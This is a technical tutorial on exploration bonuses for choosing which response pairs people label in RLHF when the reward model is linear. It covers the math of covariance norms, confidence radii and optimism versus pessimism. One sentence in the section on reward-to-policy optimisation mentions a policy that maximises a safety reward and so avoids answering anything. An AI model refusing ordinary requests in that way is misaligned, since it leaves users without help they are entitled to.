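# Exploration bonuses for collecting preference data when the reward model is linear

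## Learning a linear reward from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between responses. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to score any response, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. An exploration bonus is one way to decide which pairs people see. The algorithm adds a bonus to the score of a response, a pair or a whole policy for being uncertain, so that uncertain candidates are compared more often. When the reward model is linear, meaning that it scores a response by a weighted sum of known features, a short formula gives the size of the uncertainty. Much of the theory of these bonuses starts from this case.

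RLHF relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their running example, someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. The person prefers the second answer, and the reward model learns only from that choice.

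### One round of online RLHF

The language model is a policy π, which gives each response a probability given the prompt. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. In each round of online RLHF, a prompt x arrives, the current policy generates two responses a and b, and a person picks one. The training program adds the choice to the dataset, refits the reward model, and updates the policy to favour responses with high estimated reward. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe this loop, with both responses coming from the same policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, allow a different policy for each response.

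Developers vary a good deal in how often they repeat the loop. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) call the procedure offline if people label only responses from the initial model and the developers then train the reward model and the policy once each. Periodic RLHF repeats this at intervals with responses from the latest policy, and retrains both models from their starting points every time (their interval was 400 batches of 64 prompts). Online RLHF, in their usage, adjusts both models after every batch. Commercial practice has mostly fallen between offline and online. Xiong and colleagues report that the teams behind Anthropic's early Claude models and Meta's Llama 2 typically ran the loop weekly. The Llama 2 team also started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in its training data throughout. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online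 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) say that most pipelines still work offline.

Theorists usually treat the loop as a contextual bandit problem, in which prompts arrive independently of one another and each response counts as a single action, whatever its length.

### Fitting the reward to choices

Turning choices into scores requires some assumption about how choices depend on quality. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r*(x, a) and that the chance of a person choosing a over b depends only on the difference in reward:

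P(a beats b) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function.

If two responses have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to pick either. If the rewards differ by 1, the labeller picks the better response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. So even a labeller who follows the model perfectly will quite often pick the worse of two close responses, and one label on such a pair is only weak evidence of which is better.

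Under the linear assumption, r*(x, a) = θ*·φ(x, a), where the feature map φ gives a known vector of d numbers that describes response a to prompt x, and θ* is an unknown vector of d weights. If z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) is the feature difference between responses a and b, the difference in reward is θ*·z, and the chance that a beats b is σ(θ*·z).

Anything that a and b have in common drops out of z, so choices give information only about how rewards differ among responses to the same prompt, not about their absolute level. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1),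 so no number of comparisons will reveal the first weight, but that weight has no effect on which response is better.

To fit θ, let y be 1 if the person chose a and 0 if the person chose b. The log-likelihood of a candidate θ, which measures how well it accounts for the choices so far, is

ℓ(θ) = the sum, over past comparisons, of y log σ(θ·z) + (1 − y) log σ(−θ·z).

Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the θ that maximizes the log-likelihood. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the feature differences z as inputs and the choices y as outcomes. It has no intercept, because swapping a and b must turn a probability p into 1 − p. The log-likelihood is concave, so standard solvers can maximize it easily. After a single comparison, however, it keeps rising as θ grows along z, so no finite θ is best. Bounding the length of θ, as Zhu and colleagues do, ensures that a finite maximum exists,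 as does adding a small penalty on length.

The gradient of ℓ is the sum of (y − σ(θ·z)) z over past comparisons. Each comparison contributes a multiple of its own z, and the contribution is larger when the model gave the observed choice a lower probability. The gradient has no component in a direction orthogonal to every z so far, so the estimate's value in that direction comes from the penalty or the starting point rather than from people's choices.

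### From reward to policy

The simplest policy, which always produces the response with the highest estimated reward r, tends to do badly because the estimate is unreliable for responses unlike the ones people compared, and optimising hard against it exploits its errors. This greedy policy also loses all variety. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a policy that maximises a safety reward and so tends to avoid answering anything.

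RLHF therefore maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation runs over prompts and over responses from π. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) over the same prompts and responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The KL coefficient β sets the price of separation. The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

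π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In words, it is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β). Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, that the reference policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and that the rarer one has a reward higher by 1. With β = 1 its probability rises to 23%, and with β = 0.25 it rises to 86%. The solution stays random for any positive β, and a response that the reference policy can never produce stays at zero. With a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over all possible responses. Developers approach the solution gradually instead, often with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation.

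*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which does without a separate reward model. Solving the closed form for the reward gives r(x, a) = β log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x), so every policy implies a reward. The Z(x) terms cancel in the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry likelihood becomes a function of the policy alone. For a winning response w and a losing response l, the DPO loss is −log σ(β log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x))), and gradient descent on the sum of these losses trains the policy directly. If the policy is exactly the reference policy reweighted by a linear reward, the quantity inside σ is again θ·z, and DPO is the same logistic regression as before. Several exploration algorithms keep this loss and add a term to it. It is unsettled whether dropping the reward model makes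 the results worse. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that it depends on how well the policy can represent the preferences, on the amount of data and on how wrong the model is. Asghari and colleagues tried several methods without a reward model and found none that competed with their online algorithm.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

Good preference data is slow and expensive to collect, and some pairs waste the labeller's time. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. By their measure of uncertainty, the least informative pair among sixteen generated responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which are two wordings of one answer. The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.", which requires the labeller to make a judgement about content.

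Their algorithm matched offline RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000, on pairs that it selected this way. The selection of pairs explains only part of this gain, because the algorithm also updated both models online, which helped considerably by itself. The labels came from a reward model that simulated human labellers.

If the comparisons in a fixed dataset hardly cover some direction in feature space, more labels of the same kind may not help. Zhu and colleagues constructed a linear problem with four possible responses in which the greedy policy for the maximum-likelihood reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of labels above one. For fixed data, they propose pessimism, which penalizes a policy in proportion to how uncertain its reward is. An exploration bonus is roughly the same correction with the opposite sign. It makes sense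 only when more labels will be collected, because the learner can use them to discover that the bonus overrated a response.

The number of possible responses from a language model grows exponentially with response length, and Xiong and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can cover the whole space of prompts and responses.

Online collection helps because the responses that people compare change along with the policy. But the usual method is passive sampling, which draws both responses from the current policy and has no term for uncertainty. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, point out that exploration then depends entirely on the policy's randomness, and may never reach the best response if the policy gives it a small probability. For example, a kind of response that turns up once in 10,000 draws has about an 18% chance of appearing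 in 1,000 comparisons (2,000 draws).

### Earning reward and ending with a good policy

Which pairs are worth showing depends on the goal. If the goal is to do well throughout data collection, the measure is regret, the sum of J(π*) − J(π_t) over all rounds t. This is the total value lost by not using the best policy π* from the start. (Some theorists measure the loss in win probability instead of reward, including Zhang and colleagues, who call it preference regret.) The goal may instead be to end with a good policy or an accurate estimate of θ*, regardless of how good the responses were along the way. Regret seems the right measure when the labellers are customers who wanted a useful answer. With paid annotators, it is harder to see why a poor response in round 50 should matter if the final model is good.

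The most useful comparison available may be between two responses that both look poor but differ in a feature that no earlier comparison has touched, even though showing them earns little reward. Zhu and colleagues describe a purely exploratory strategy, which ignores reward and searches for the prompt and pair of responses whose feature difference past comparisons cover worst, as measured by the covariance-weighted norm. An algorithm with low regret can show low-reward pairs only occasionally.

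Xiong and colleagues avoid the conflict by using a different policy for each response. The first policy maximises estimated reward minus the KL penalty, and the second is chosen to make the comparison informative. They count only the first policy's value, so a poor second response isn't penalised. Whether this is fair depends again on who has to read the second response.

Under suitable conditions, a guarantee on regret also gives a guarantee on the final policy. If the total regret after T rounds is R, a policy picked at random from those rounds falls short of the best by R/T on average. Regret that grows like √T therefore gives a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√T. The reverse doesn't hold, because a method that explores until the last round can end with an excellent policy and regret proportional to T.

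### What linearity assumes about a language model

For a language model, φ(x, a) is usually the final hidden state, the vector that the network computes just before it predicts the next word. Liu and colleagues list its length as 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 in GPT-3. The linear assumption then means that a weighted sum of these numbers gives the true reward, that the numbers stay fixed during preference training, and that only the weights in one final layer need learning.

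In practice, developers build a reward model by replacing a pretrained model's output layer with a linear layer that produces a single score. They then usually train the whole network, so the features change as well. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method they analyse, allowed further training of the features, and that they hold φ fixed to keep the analysis simple. Asghari and colleagues also train the whole network. They report that replacing the linear layer with a small neural network brought no improvement in those of their algorithms that have no exploration term. This suggests that assuming a linear last layer matters little and that fixing the features is the more serious simplification. The evidence is weak, though, because a linear layer can fit the rewards more easily when the network beneath it can adapt.

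Zhang and colleagues use the linear reward model only to measure uncertainty. To compute φ, they average the last hidden states of a frozen network over the words of the response and reduce the result's dimension with a fixed random projection. They train the policy with a modified DPO loss. Their guarantee requires the true reward to be linear in φ, but the practical algorithm uses the same uncertainty formula whether or not it is.

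A linear reward model with frozen features can miss things people care about. Suppose readers like detail in a correct answer and dislike it in a wrong one. If the hidden state has one number for detail and one for correctness, no weighted sum of the two captures this preference, so the model needs another feature for their combination. The model also uses a single vector θ* for all annotators. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the estimated reward, and a richer φ that describes only the prompt and the response would not remove this bias.

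Keeping the features φ fixed makes past comparisons simple to record. Each comparison contributes one vector z that never changes, and the uncertainty formula depends only on these vectors. An algorithm can therefore compute how poorly the data covers a new pair before anyone labels it. If the features change during training, the stored vectors go out of date, and the algorithm has to recompute them or accept the error.

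## How uncertainty about a reward difference is measured

For a new pair with feature difference z, a reward model with fitted weights θ̂ predicts a reward difference of θ̂·z, while the true weights θ* give a difference of θ*·z. An exploration bonus depends on how far apart these two numbers could plausibly be. In the linear case, one can bound the gap by bounding the error in the weights and then calculating how much that error could change the prediction for that pair.

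### The covariance matrix

The derivation starts from the matrix

Σ = λI + the sum of z zᵀ over all past comparisons.

Here z zᵀ is the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth coordinates of z, and I is the identity matrix. The small positive constant λ makes Σ invertible even before the first label. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀΣu equals λ plus the sum of (u·z)² over past comparisons, so it is large if past pairs often differed a lot along u. The usual name for Σ is the covariance matrix, although strictly it is a sum of squares. (Zhu and colleagues divide the sum by the number of comparisons, which changes the units of λ and of the bounds but nothing else.)

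The covariance-weighted norm of a new z is √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). From here on, "norm" means this quantity and "length" means the ordinary length of a vector.

Take a case with two features, say politeness and accuracy. Let λ = 1, and suppose that people have made ten comparisons, all between responses that were equally accurate and differed by 1 in politeness. Each has z = (1, 0), so Σ is diagonal with entries 11 and 1, and the norm of any z = (z₁, z₂) is √(z₁²/11 + z₂²). Three new pairs, all with differences of length 1, then have quite different norms:

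- (1, 0), which differs only in politeness: 0.30
- (0.6, 0.8), which differs in both: 0.82
- (0, 1), which differs only in accuracy: 1

For the mixed pair, accuracy accounts for 64% of the squared length but 95% of the squared norm. The norm also depends on the length of z. A pair with z = (0, 0.1) differs only in the untested feature, but its norm is just 0.1 because two nearly identical responses can't differ much in reward. The norm therefore measures uncertainty about a pair's reward difference, not just how unfamiliar the direction of z is.

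Xiong and colleagues explain the norm in terms of two candidate weight vectors, θ₁ and θ₂. The sum of ((θ₁ − θ₂)·z)² over the past comparisons measures how much their predictions differ on those comparisons, and adding λ times the squared length of θ₁ − θ₂ gives (θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀΣ(θ₁ − θ₂). The norm of a new z is the largest possible ratio of the difference between their predictions for the new pair to the square root of that total. In the example, two candidates that differ by 1 only in the accuracy weight make the same predictions for all ten past comparisons, so the total is λ = 1. Their predictions for the pair (0, 1) differ by 1, which gives a ratio of 1. Two candidates that differ by 1 only in the politeness weight have a total of 11, and their predictions for the pair (1, 0) differ by 1, which gives a ratio of 1/√11, or about 0.30.

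### From the weights to a pair

Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted weights are close to the true ones when Σ measures the distance. In the form that Xiong and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ c, where c = C √((d + log(1/δ))/κ² + λB²).

C is a numerical constant, B is an upper limit on the length of θ*, and the curvature constant κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed reward differences. The weight vectors that satisfy the inequality form the confidence ellipsoid around θ̂, and c is the confidence radius. In the two-feature example, the ellipsoid is an ellipse that extends 0.30c on either side of θ̂ in the politeness weight and c on either side in the accuracy weight.

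The proof compares the noise in the labels with the curvature of the log-likelihood. At θ*, each term (y − σ(θ*·z)) z of the gradient has mean zero, because σ(θ*·z) is the true probability that y = 1. The gradient at θ* therefore comes only from label noise, and it moves θ̂ away from θ*. If g is this gradient, gᵀΣ⁻¹g has mean at most d/4 for any number of comparisons, because Σ grows in the same directions as the noise. The log(1/δ) term allows for unlucky labels.

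The curvature limits how far the noise can move the estimate. It equals the sum of σ′(θ·z) z zᵀ, where σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is the slope of the logistic function. Since every slope is at least κ, the curvature in any direction is at least κ times the contribution of the past comparisons to Σ. Noise of size √(d + log(1/δ)) therefore gives an error of order √(d + log(1/δ))/κ. The remaining term, λB², accounts for the λI in Σ, which does not come from data.

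The step from weights to a pair uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Writing (θ̂ − θ*)·z as the dot product of Σ^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ*) and Σ^(−1/2)z gives

|θ̂·z − θ*·z| ≤ √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*)) × √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) ≤ c √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

For every z, some point on the surface of the ellipsoid attains this bound. The largest reward difference for a pair over all weights in the ellipsoid is therefore θ̂·z + c √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). The second term is the standard form of the exploration bonus.

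### What goes into the confidence radius

The bound includes a factor of √d, where d is the dimension. For the 4,096 features of a typical hidden state, √d is 64. A bound for one pair fixed in advance would not need this factor, since the error along a single z doesn't depend much on how many other weights there are. The factor is needed to make the bound hold for every pair at once. An algorithm that searches many pairs for a large bonus needs that guarantee, because with a single-pair bound the search would tend to find the pairs for which the bound fails.

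The failure probability δ has little effect by comparison. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 13.8, which increases the noise term by only about 0.1% when there are 4,096 features.

The constant λ determines how uncertain an untested direction is. If no comparison has tested the direction of z, its norm is its length divided by √λ, so a z of length 1 has norm 1 for λ = 1 and norm 10 for λ = 0.01. Zhu and colleagues suggest a value that balances the two terms in c, which is (d + log(1/δ))/(κB)² in the notation used here. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound that sets λ to about 1.1 million for 4,096 features if feature vectors and weights have length at most 1. In the paper's experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 features, the corresponding constant is at most 0.8.

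The radius above also assumes that nobody chose the pairs in the light of earlier labels, which is exactly what an exploration bonus does. Zhang and colleagues use a radius that remains valid in this case and in all rounds at once:

c = (c₀/κ) (√λ S + √(2 log(√(det Σ / det λI) / δ))).

Here c₀ is a numerical constant, S is the upper limit on the length of θ*, and det is the determinant. If all feature differences have length at most 1, the logarithm of det Σ / det λI is at most d log(1 + T/(λd)) after T comparisons. So the radius now grows with T, but only about as fast as √(d log T), while the norm in a direction that keeps receiving comparisons falls like 1/√T.

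### Lopsided comparisons and the constant κ

If R is the largest reward difference that the assumptions allow, then κ = σ(R)(1 − σ(R)) = 1/(2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)), which shrinks exponentially as R grows.

| Largest reward difference R | Chance that the better response wins at R | κ | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,028 |

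With R = 10, a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the worse response of the most lopsided pair about once in 22,000 comparisons. A few hundred unanimous labels therefore fit a reward difference of 10 about as well as one of 12. Since c is roughly proportional to 1/κ and the norm shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, the number of labels needed for a given guarantee grows roughly as 1/κ². Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of labels by about 870, and raising it from 1 to 10 multiplies the number by about 19 million.

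(Sources differ on which way up to write κ. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, define it as the largest inverse slope, so their κ exceeds 22,028 for rewards between −5 and 5.)

R is easy to understate. Zhu and colleagues compute κ at LB in the statement of their lemma, where L is the largest length of a feature vector. Their proof uses 2LB, which is correct because the feature vectors of two responses can point in opposite directions. Xiong and colleagues also print LB. If LB = 5, using 2LB instead reduces κ by a factor of almost 150.

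Li and colleagues measured κ while training a reward model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the convention used here, κ was about 0.006 (1/κ was 172 ± 85), which corresponds to a largest reward difference of about 5. Values like the one in the middle row of the table therefore occur in practice.

The guarantee is loose even when κ is favourable. In the two-feature example, take R = 1, S = 1 and δ = 5%, and set c₀ to 1 in the radius that Zhang and colleagues use. Then c is about 20, and the bound on the error for the pair (1, 0) is about 6, although no reward difference can exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.5 would take about 2,300 comparisons along (1, 0). People who implement the bonus therefore usually tune c. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a multiplier that keeps the typical bonus at a steady size. If an algorithm only ranks pairs by their norm, c has no effect.

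Part of the looseness comes from a shortcut in the proof, which treats every past comparison as if it had the smallest possible slope. A comparison between nearly equal responses has a slope close to 1/4 and constrains the weights far more than the shortcut assumes. *UCB-based Algorithms for Multinomial Logistic Regression Bandits* (2021) traces the factor in the radius to this shortcut and uses the local slopes to obtain a smaller confidence region, which is no longer an ellipsoid. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) had already used local slopes for bandits with yes-or-no rewards. One of its algorithms has regret of order d√T plus a term of order (d²/κ) log²T, so κ does not affect the leading term. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) likewise removes the direct 1/κ factor from the width of the bound, once there is a minimum amount of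 data.

Li and colleagues apply the idea to preferences. They weight each z zᵀ by the slope of its comparison, which replaces Σ with a matrix H and gives a radius of order √d without κ (up to logarithms). Since H is at least κΣ in every direction, their result implies an error of order √(d/κ) in terms of Σ, instead of √d/κ. The factor due to κ falls from 150 to 12 for R = 5, and from 22,028 to 148 for R = 10.

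They believe, but don't prove, that a bound on rewards can't avoid the remaining √κ. The bandit results without κ in the leading term concern choice probabilities, which are easy to predict when one option is much better than the other. Reward differences of 9 and 10 give winning chances of 99.988% and 99.995%, so a model that confuses them is off by a whole unit of reward but by less than 0.01 percentage points in the predicted probability. Kayal and colleagues remove the dependence on κ from their regret bound with an algorithm that gradually restricts itself to closely matched pairs. Their bound also concerns choice probabilities.

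### A Bayesian reading

A Bayesian would describe the uncertainty by a probability distribution over θ. Suppose that before any labels arrive, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4/λ, independently of the others. The distribution after the labels (the posterior) has no simple formula, because the logistic likelihood isn't normal. But near its peak it is approximately normal, and the inverse of its covariance is

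(λ/4)I + the sum of σ′(θ̂·z) z zᵀ over past comparisons,

with θ̂ now the location of the peak. If all past comparisons were close, every slope is about 1/4 and this matrix is Σ/4. The posterior variance of the reward difference θ·z is then 4 zᵀΣ⁻¹z, or four times the squared norm. If some comparisons were lopsided, the variance lies between 4 and 1/κ times the squared norm. So the norm tracks the posterior standard deviation well when κ is near 1/4 and may do so poorly when κ is tiny.

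In the two-feature example with R = 1, the standard deviation for the pair (1, 0) is between 0.60 and 0.68, about a tenth of the guaranteed bound of 6. The bound is larger because, unlike the standard deviation, it has to hold for all pairs, all rounds and the worst slopes.

The two approaches largely agree when there is plenty of data. Zhu and colleagues show that, without a prior, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the slope-weighted sum. In small samples the prior still matters, most of all in directions that no comparison has measured, where all the variance comes from the prior.

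Kayal and colleagues use a version that doesn't require a list of features. They start from a kernel k(a, a′), which gives the similarity of two options, and define the similarity of two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) as k(a, a′) + k(b, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′). If the kernel is the dot product of feature vectors, the similarity of two pairs is the dot product of their feature differences, and the standard formula for posterior variance in kernel regression reduces to λ zᵀΣ⁻¹z. The same formula still gives a finite uncertainty for each pair when the kernel corresponds to infinitely many features.

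The labels do not appear in Σ. If the labeller's choices repeatedly contradict the model's predictions, the norm falls exactly as much as if they had agreed. A person would probably become less sure of the model in that situation, and might wonder whether the features were wrong. Neither the norm nor the posterior accounts for that possibility, because both assume the reward is linear in the features.

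### Why the norm must be of a difference

When people score single responses, algorithms give each response its own uncertainty, √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) with φ = φ(x, a), and add this to its estimated reward. This method does not work properly when people compare responses instead.

Suppose that every response has the same first feature, equal to 1. Comparisons never test this feature because it cancels in the difference between two responses. With λ = 1, it therefore adds 1 to the squared norm of every response's feature vector, however many comparisons are collected. In the earlier example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), Σ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100 after 99 comparisons. The norm of (1, 1) is then 1.005, while the norm of the difference (0, 1) is 0.1. After 9,999 comparisons, the norm of the difference falls to 0.01, but the norm of (1, 1) is still 1.00005. A smaller λ would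 make the norm of (1, 1) larger, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

The contribution from features that all responses share is added inside the square root, where it shrinks the effect of the features that differ. Adding the same amount to every bonus outside the square root would leave the ranking unchanged. For example, before any comparisons and with λ = 1, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) have norms of 1 and 1.12, so the response that is unusual in the second feature gets a bonus only 0.12c larger, even though the norm of their difference is 0.5.

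A remedy is to subtract a reference vector v from every feature vector before computing the norm. This shifts all estimated rewards by the same θ̂·v, so it doesn't affect which policy has the highest estimated reward, but it does change the uncertainty. With v = (1, 0), the norm of (1, 1) − v is the norm of the difference, and it shrinks as it should. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v. Xiong and colleagues usually use the average feature vector of the reference policy's responses, so the norm measures uncertainty about the improvement over that policy.

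Features that describe the prompt are the same for all responses to it. Subtracting the same reference v for every prompt cancels these features only when they match those in v. Subtracting a separate reference for each prompt, such as another response to the same prompt, always cancels them.

Measuring uncertainty about differences also combines information from separate comparisons. With one-hot features, each response has its own feature, which is 1 for that response and 0 for all others. If people have compared a with b ten times and b with c ten times, and λ is negligible, the squared norm is 1/10 for each of these pairs and 1/5 for a and c, which nobody has compared directly. If no chain of comparisons connects two responses, the squared norm of their difference grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Zhu and colleagues note that with one-hot features the sum of z zᵀ is the Laplacian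 matrix of the graph of comparisons, a standard way to describe such connections.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, build Σ from differences, but their bonus is the norm of a policy's average feature vector, with no reference vector. For one-hot features they then replace the norm with 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times a response has appeared in the data. For a single response, this is exact if Σ sums the vectors of single responses, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but not if it sums differences. If people have compared two responses with each other 100 times and λ = 1, the single-vector norm of either one is 0.71, and comparing them more will never bring it below that. The count formula gives 0.10, as does the norm of the difference between the two. So in this case the count that Bai and colleagues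 use in practice measures uncertainty better than the expression they derive it from.

### Averaging over a policy

A policy produces many responses, so we can define its norm as either the norm of the average feature vector or the average norm of the individual feature vectors. By Jensen's inequality, the norm of the average is never larger than the average of the norms, and it can be much smaller.

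In the two-feature example, suppose a policy produces (0, 1) relative to v half the time and (0, −1) the other half. The average vector has norm zero, so the policy's average reward relative to v is certain. This is because an error in the accuracy weight raises the estimate for half of the responses and lowers it by the same amount for the other half. Each response still has norm 1, so its own reward is as uncertain as before.

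Xiong and colleagues compare the two as penalties on uncertainty when learning from fixed data. The norm of the average gives the sharper guarantee. If v is the average feature vector of the reference policy and the ellipsoid contains θ*, it also ensures that the learned policy is no worse than the reference policy, however poor the data. The average of the norms is easier to use because it just changes the reward of each response, which any standard training method can then maximise. In DPO, it adds a margin inside the σ in the loss, equal to the uncertainty of the winning response minus that of the losing one.

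The average of the norms is also better for exploration. A bonus based on the norm of the average would be zero for the policy in the example, even though comparing its two kinds of response would directly test the accuracy weight.

### The same term with a minus sign

Both optimism and pessimism follow from the confidence ellipsoid. Let φ̄ be a policy's average feature vector, and let Ĵ be its estimated reward minus its KL penalty. Over all weights in the ellipsoid, the policy's highest value relative to v is Ĵ − θ̂·v plus a bonus of c times the norm of φ̄ − v. Its lowest value is Ĵ − θ̂·v minus the same bonus. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues omits the KL penalty and chooses the policy whose lowest value is greatest.

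The sign of the bonus determines which policy the data must cover. Suppose that θ* lies in the ellipsoid. A pessimistic learner never overrates the policy it selects, and it underrates the best policy by at most 2c times that policy's norm, so its shortfall is at most 2c times the norm of the best policy. This guarantee is good for fixed data, which need only cover the best policy. An optimistic learner never underrates the best policy, so its shortfall is at most 2c times the norm of the policy it selects. With fixed data this guarantee is nearly useless, because the learner favours policies with large norms. If more labels will come, the learner can collect comparisons that reduce the norm of the policy it selected.

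An optimistic bound gives regret that grows like √T only if comparisons can reduce the norm, and whether they can depends on the reference vector. Bai and colleagues prove such a bound using the features of single responses, and state that regret grows like √T. When all responses share a constant feature, the norm in their bound doesn't shrink, and summing the bound over T rounds gives a total proportional to T. Their argument would need to use the norm of feature differences to work in that case.

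The linear problem that Zhu and colleagues use to show the failure of the greedy policy also shows the effects of subtracting and adding the uncertainty term. The four responses have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All comparisons but one are between the first two responses, and the last is between the second and the third. The second response has a 27% chance of winning this last comparison despite its lower true reward. If it wins, the fitted model has the wrong sign on a weight that the first two responses share, and the greedy policy picks one of them. With λ = 1 and 1,000 comparisons, the first two responses both have norms of about 0.71 relative to the third, while the fourth and best response has a norm of 0.03. A pessimistic learner subtracts 0.71c from the estimated rewards of the first two and so avoids them. An optimistic learner adds 0.71c and picks one of them again, which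 loses a unit of reward each time but also produces the labels that correct the weight.

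## Why comparisons in poorly covered directions teach more

Comparing a pair with feature difference z changes the covariance matrix from Σ to Σ + z zᵀ, whichever response wins. An algorithm can therefore calculate, before anyone labels the pair, how much the comparison will reduce uncertainty about that pair and every other pair. The reduction is larger for pairs with larger norms, which is the main argument for using the norm as a bonus.

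### What one comparison changes

The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the new inverse:

(Σ + z zᵀ)⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹z zᵀΣ⁻¹ / (1 + s²),

where s² = zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the squared norm of z before the comparison. This update takes about d² operations, while inverting the matrix from scratch takes about d³. With 4,096 features, that is 17 million instead of 69 billion.

By this formula, the squared norm of z falls from s² to s²/(1 + s²). A norm of 1 falls to 0.71, but a norm of 0.1 falls only to 0.0995. For any other feature difference w, the squared norm falls by (wᵀΣ⁻¹z)²/(1 + s²), so a comparison also reduces the uncertainty about untested pairs that overlap with it. In the two-feature example, Σ was diagonal with entries 11 and 1 after ten comparisons that differed only in politeness. If people now compare the mixed pair (0.6, 0.8), the norm of the accuracy pair (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0.79, while the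 norm of the politeness pair (1, 0) falls only from 0.302 to 0.299.

The determinant combines the progress in all directions into one number. Each comparison multiplies det Σ by 1 + s², so log det Σ grows by log(1 + s²). For a fixed confidence radius, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det Σ), so this gain measures how much of the ellipsoid the comparison removes. In the example, asking about (0, 1) gains log 2 = 0.69 and removes 29% of the volume. Asking about (1, 0) gains log(12/11) = 0.09 and removes 4%. It would take eleven more politeness comparisons to gain as much as one comparison on accuracy. (Choosing comparisons to maximise det Σ is known in statistics as D-optimal design.)

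### Why large norms run out

The gains over a whole run have a limit. Let s_t be the norm of the pair that people compare in round t, just before they compare it. If every feature difference has length at most 1, then after T rounds

the sum of log(1 + s_t²) = log(det Σ / det λI) ≤ d log(1 + T/(λd)).

The equality holds because each round multiplies the determinant by 1 + s_t². The inequality holds because each comparison adds at most 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ, and the determinant, which is their product, is largest for a given sum when they are all equal. After T comparisons, the determinant is therefore largest if each of the d eigenvalues has risen from λ to λ + T/d.

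Since min(1, s²) is never more than 2 log(1 + s²), it follows that

the sum of min(1, s_t²) ≤ 2d log(1 + T/(λd)).

By the elliptical potential lemma, the sum of the squared norms over T comparisons grows only with the logarithm of T, so most comparisons in a long run must have small norms.

Xiong and colleagues quote a version that counts the exceptions. Over any number of rounds, the norm exceeds a threshold h at most

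(3d / log(1 + h²)) × log(1 + 1/(λ log(1 + h²)))

times. With d = 10, λ = 1 and h = 0.5, this comes to 228. The bound is generous: applying the determinant inequality only to the rounds with norms above 0.5 lowers it to 112. A learner that tests ten perpendicular directions one at a time, with differences of length 1, exceeds the threshold just 30 times, because the norm in each direction goes from 1 to 0.71 to 0.58 and then to 0.5. The choice of λ matters less than one might expect. Lowering it to 0.01 makes every untested direction ten times as uncertain but raises the bound only from 228 to 821.

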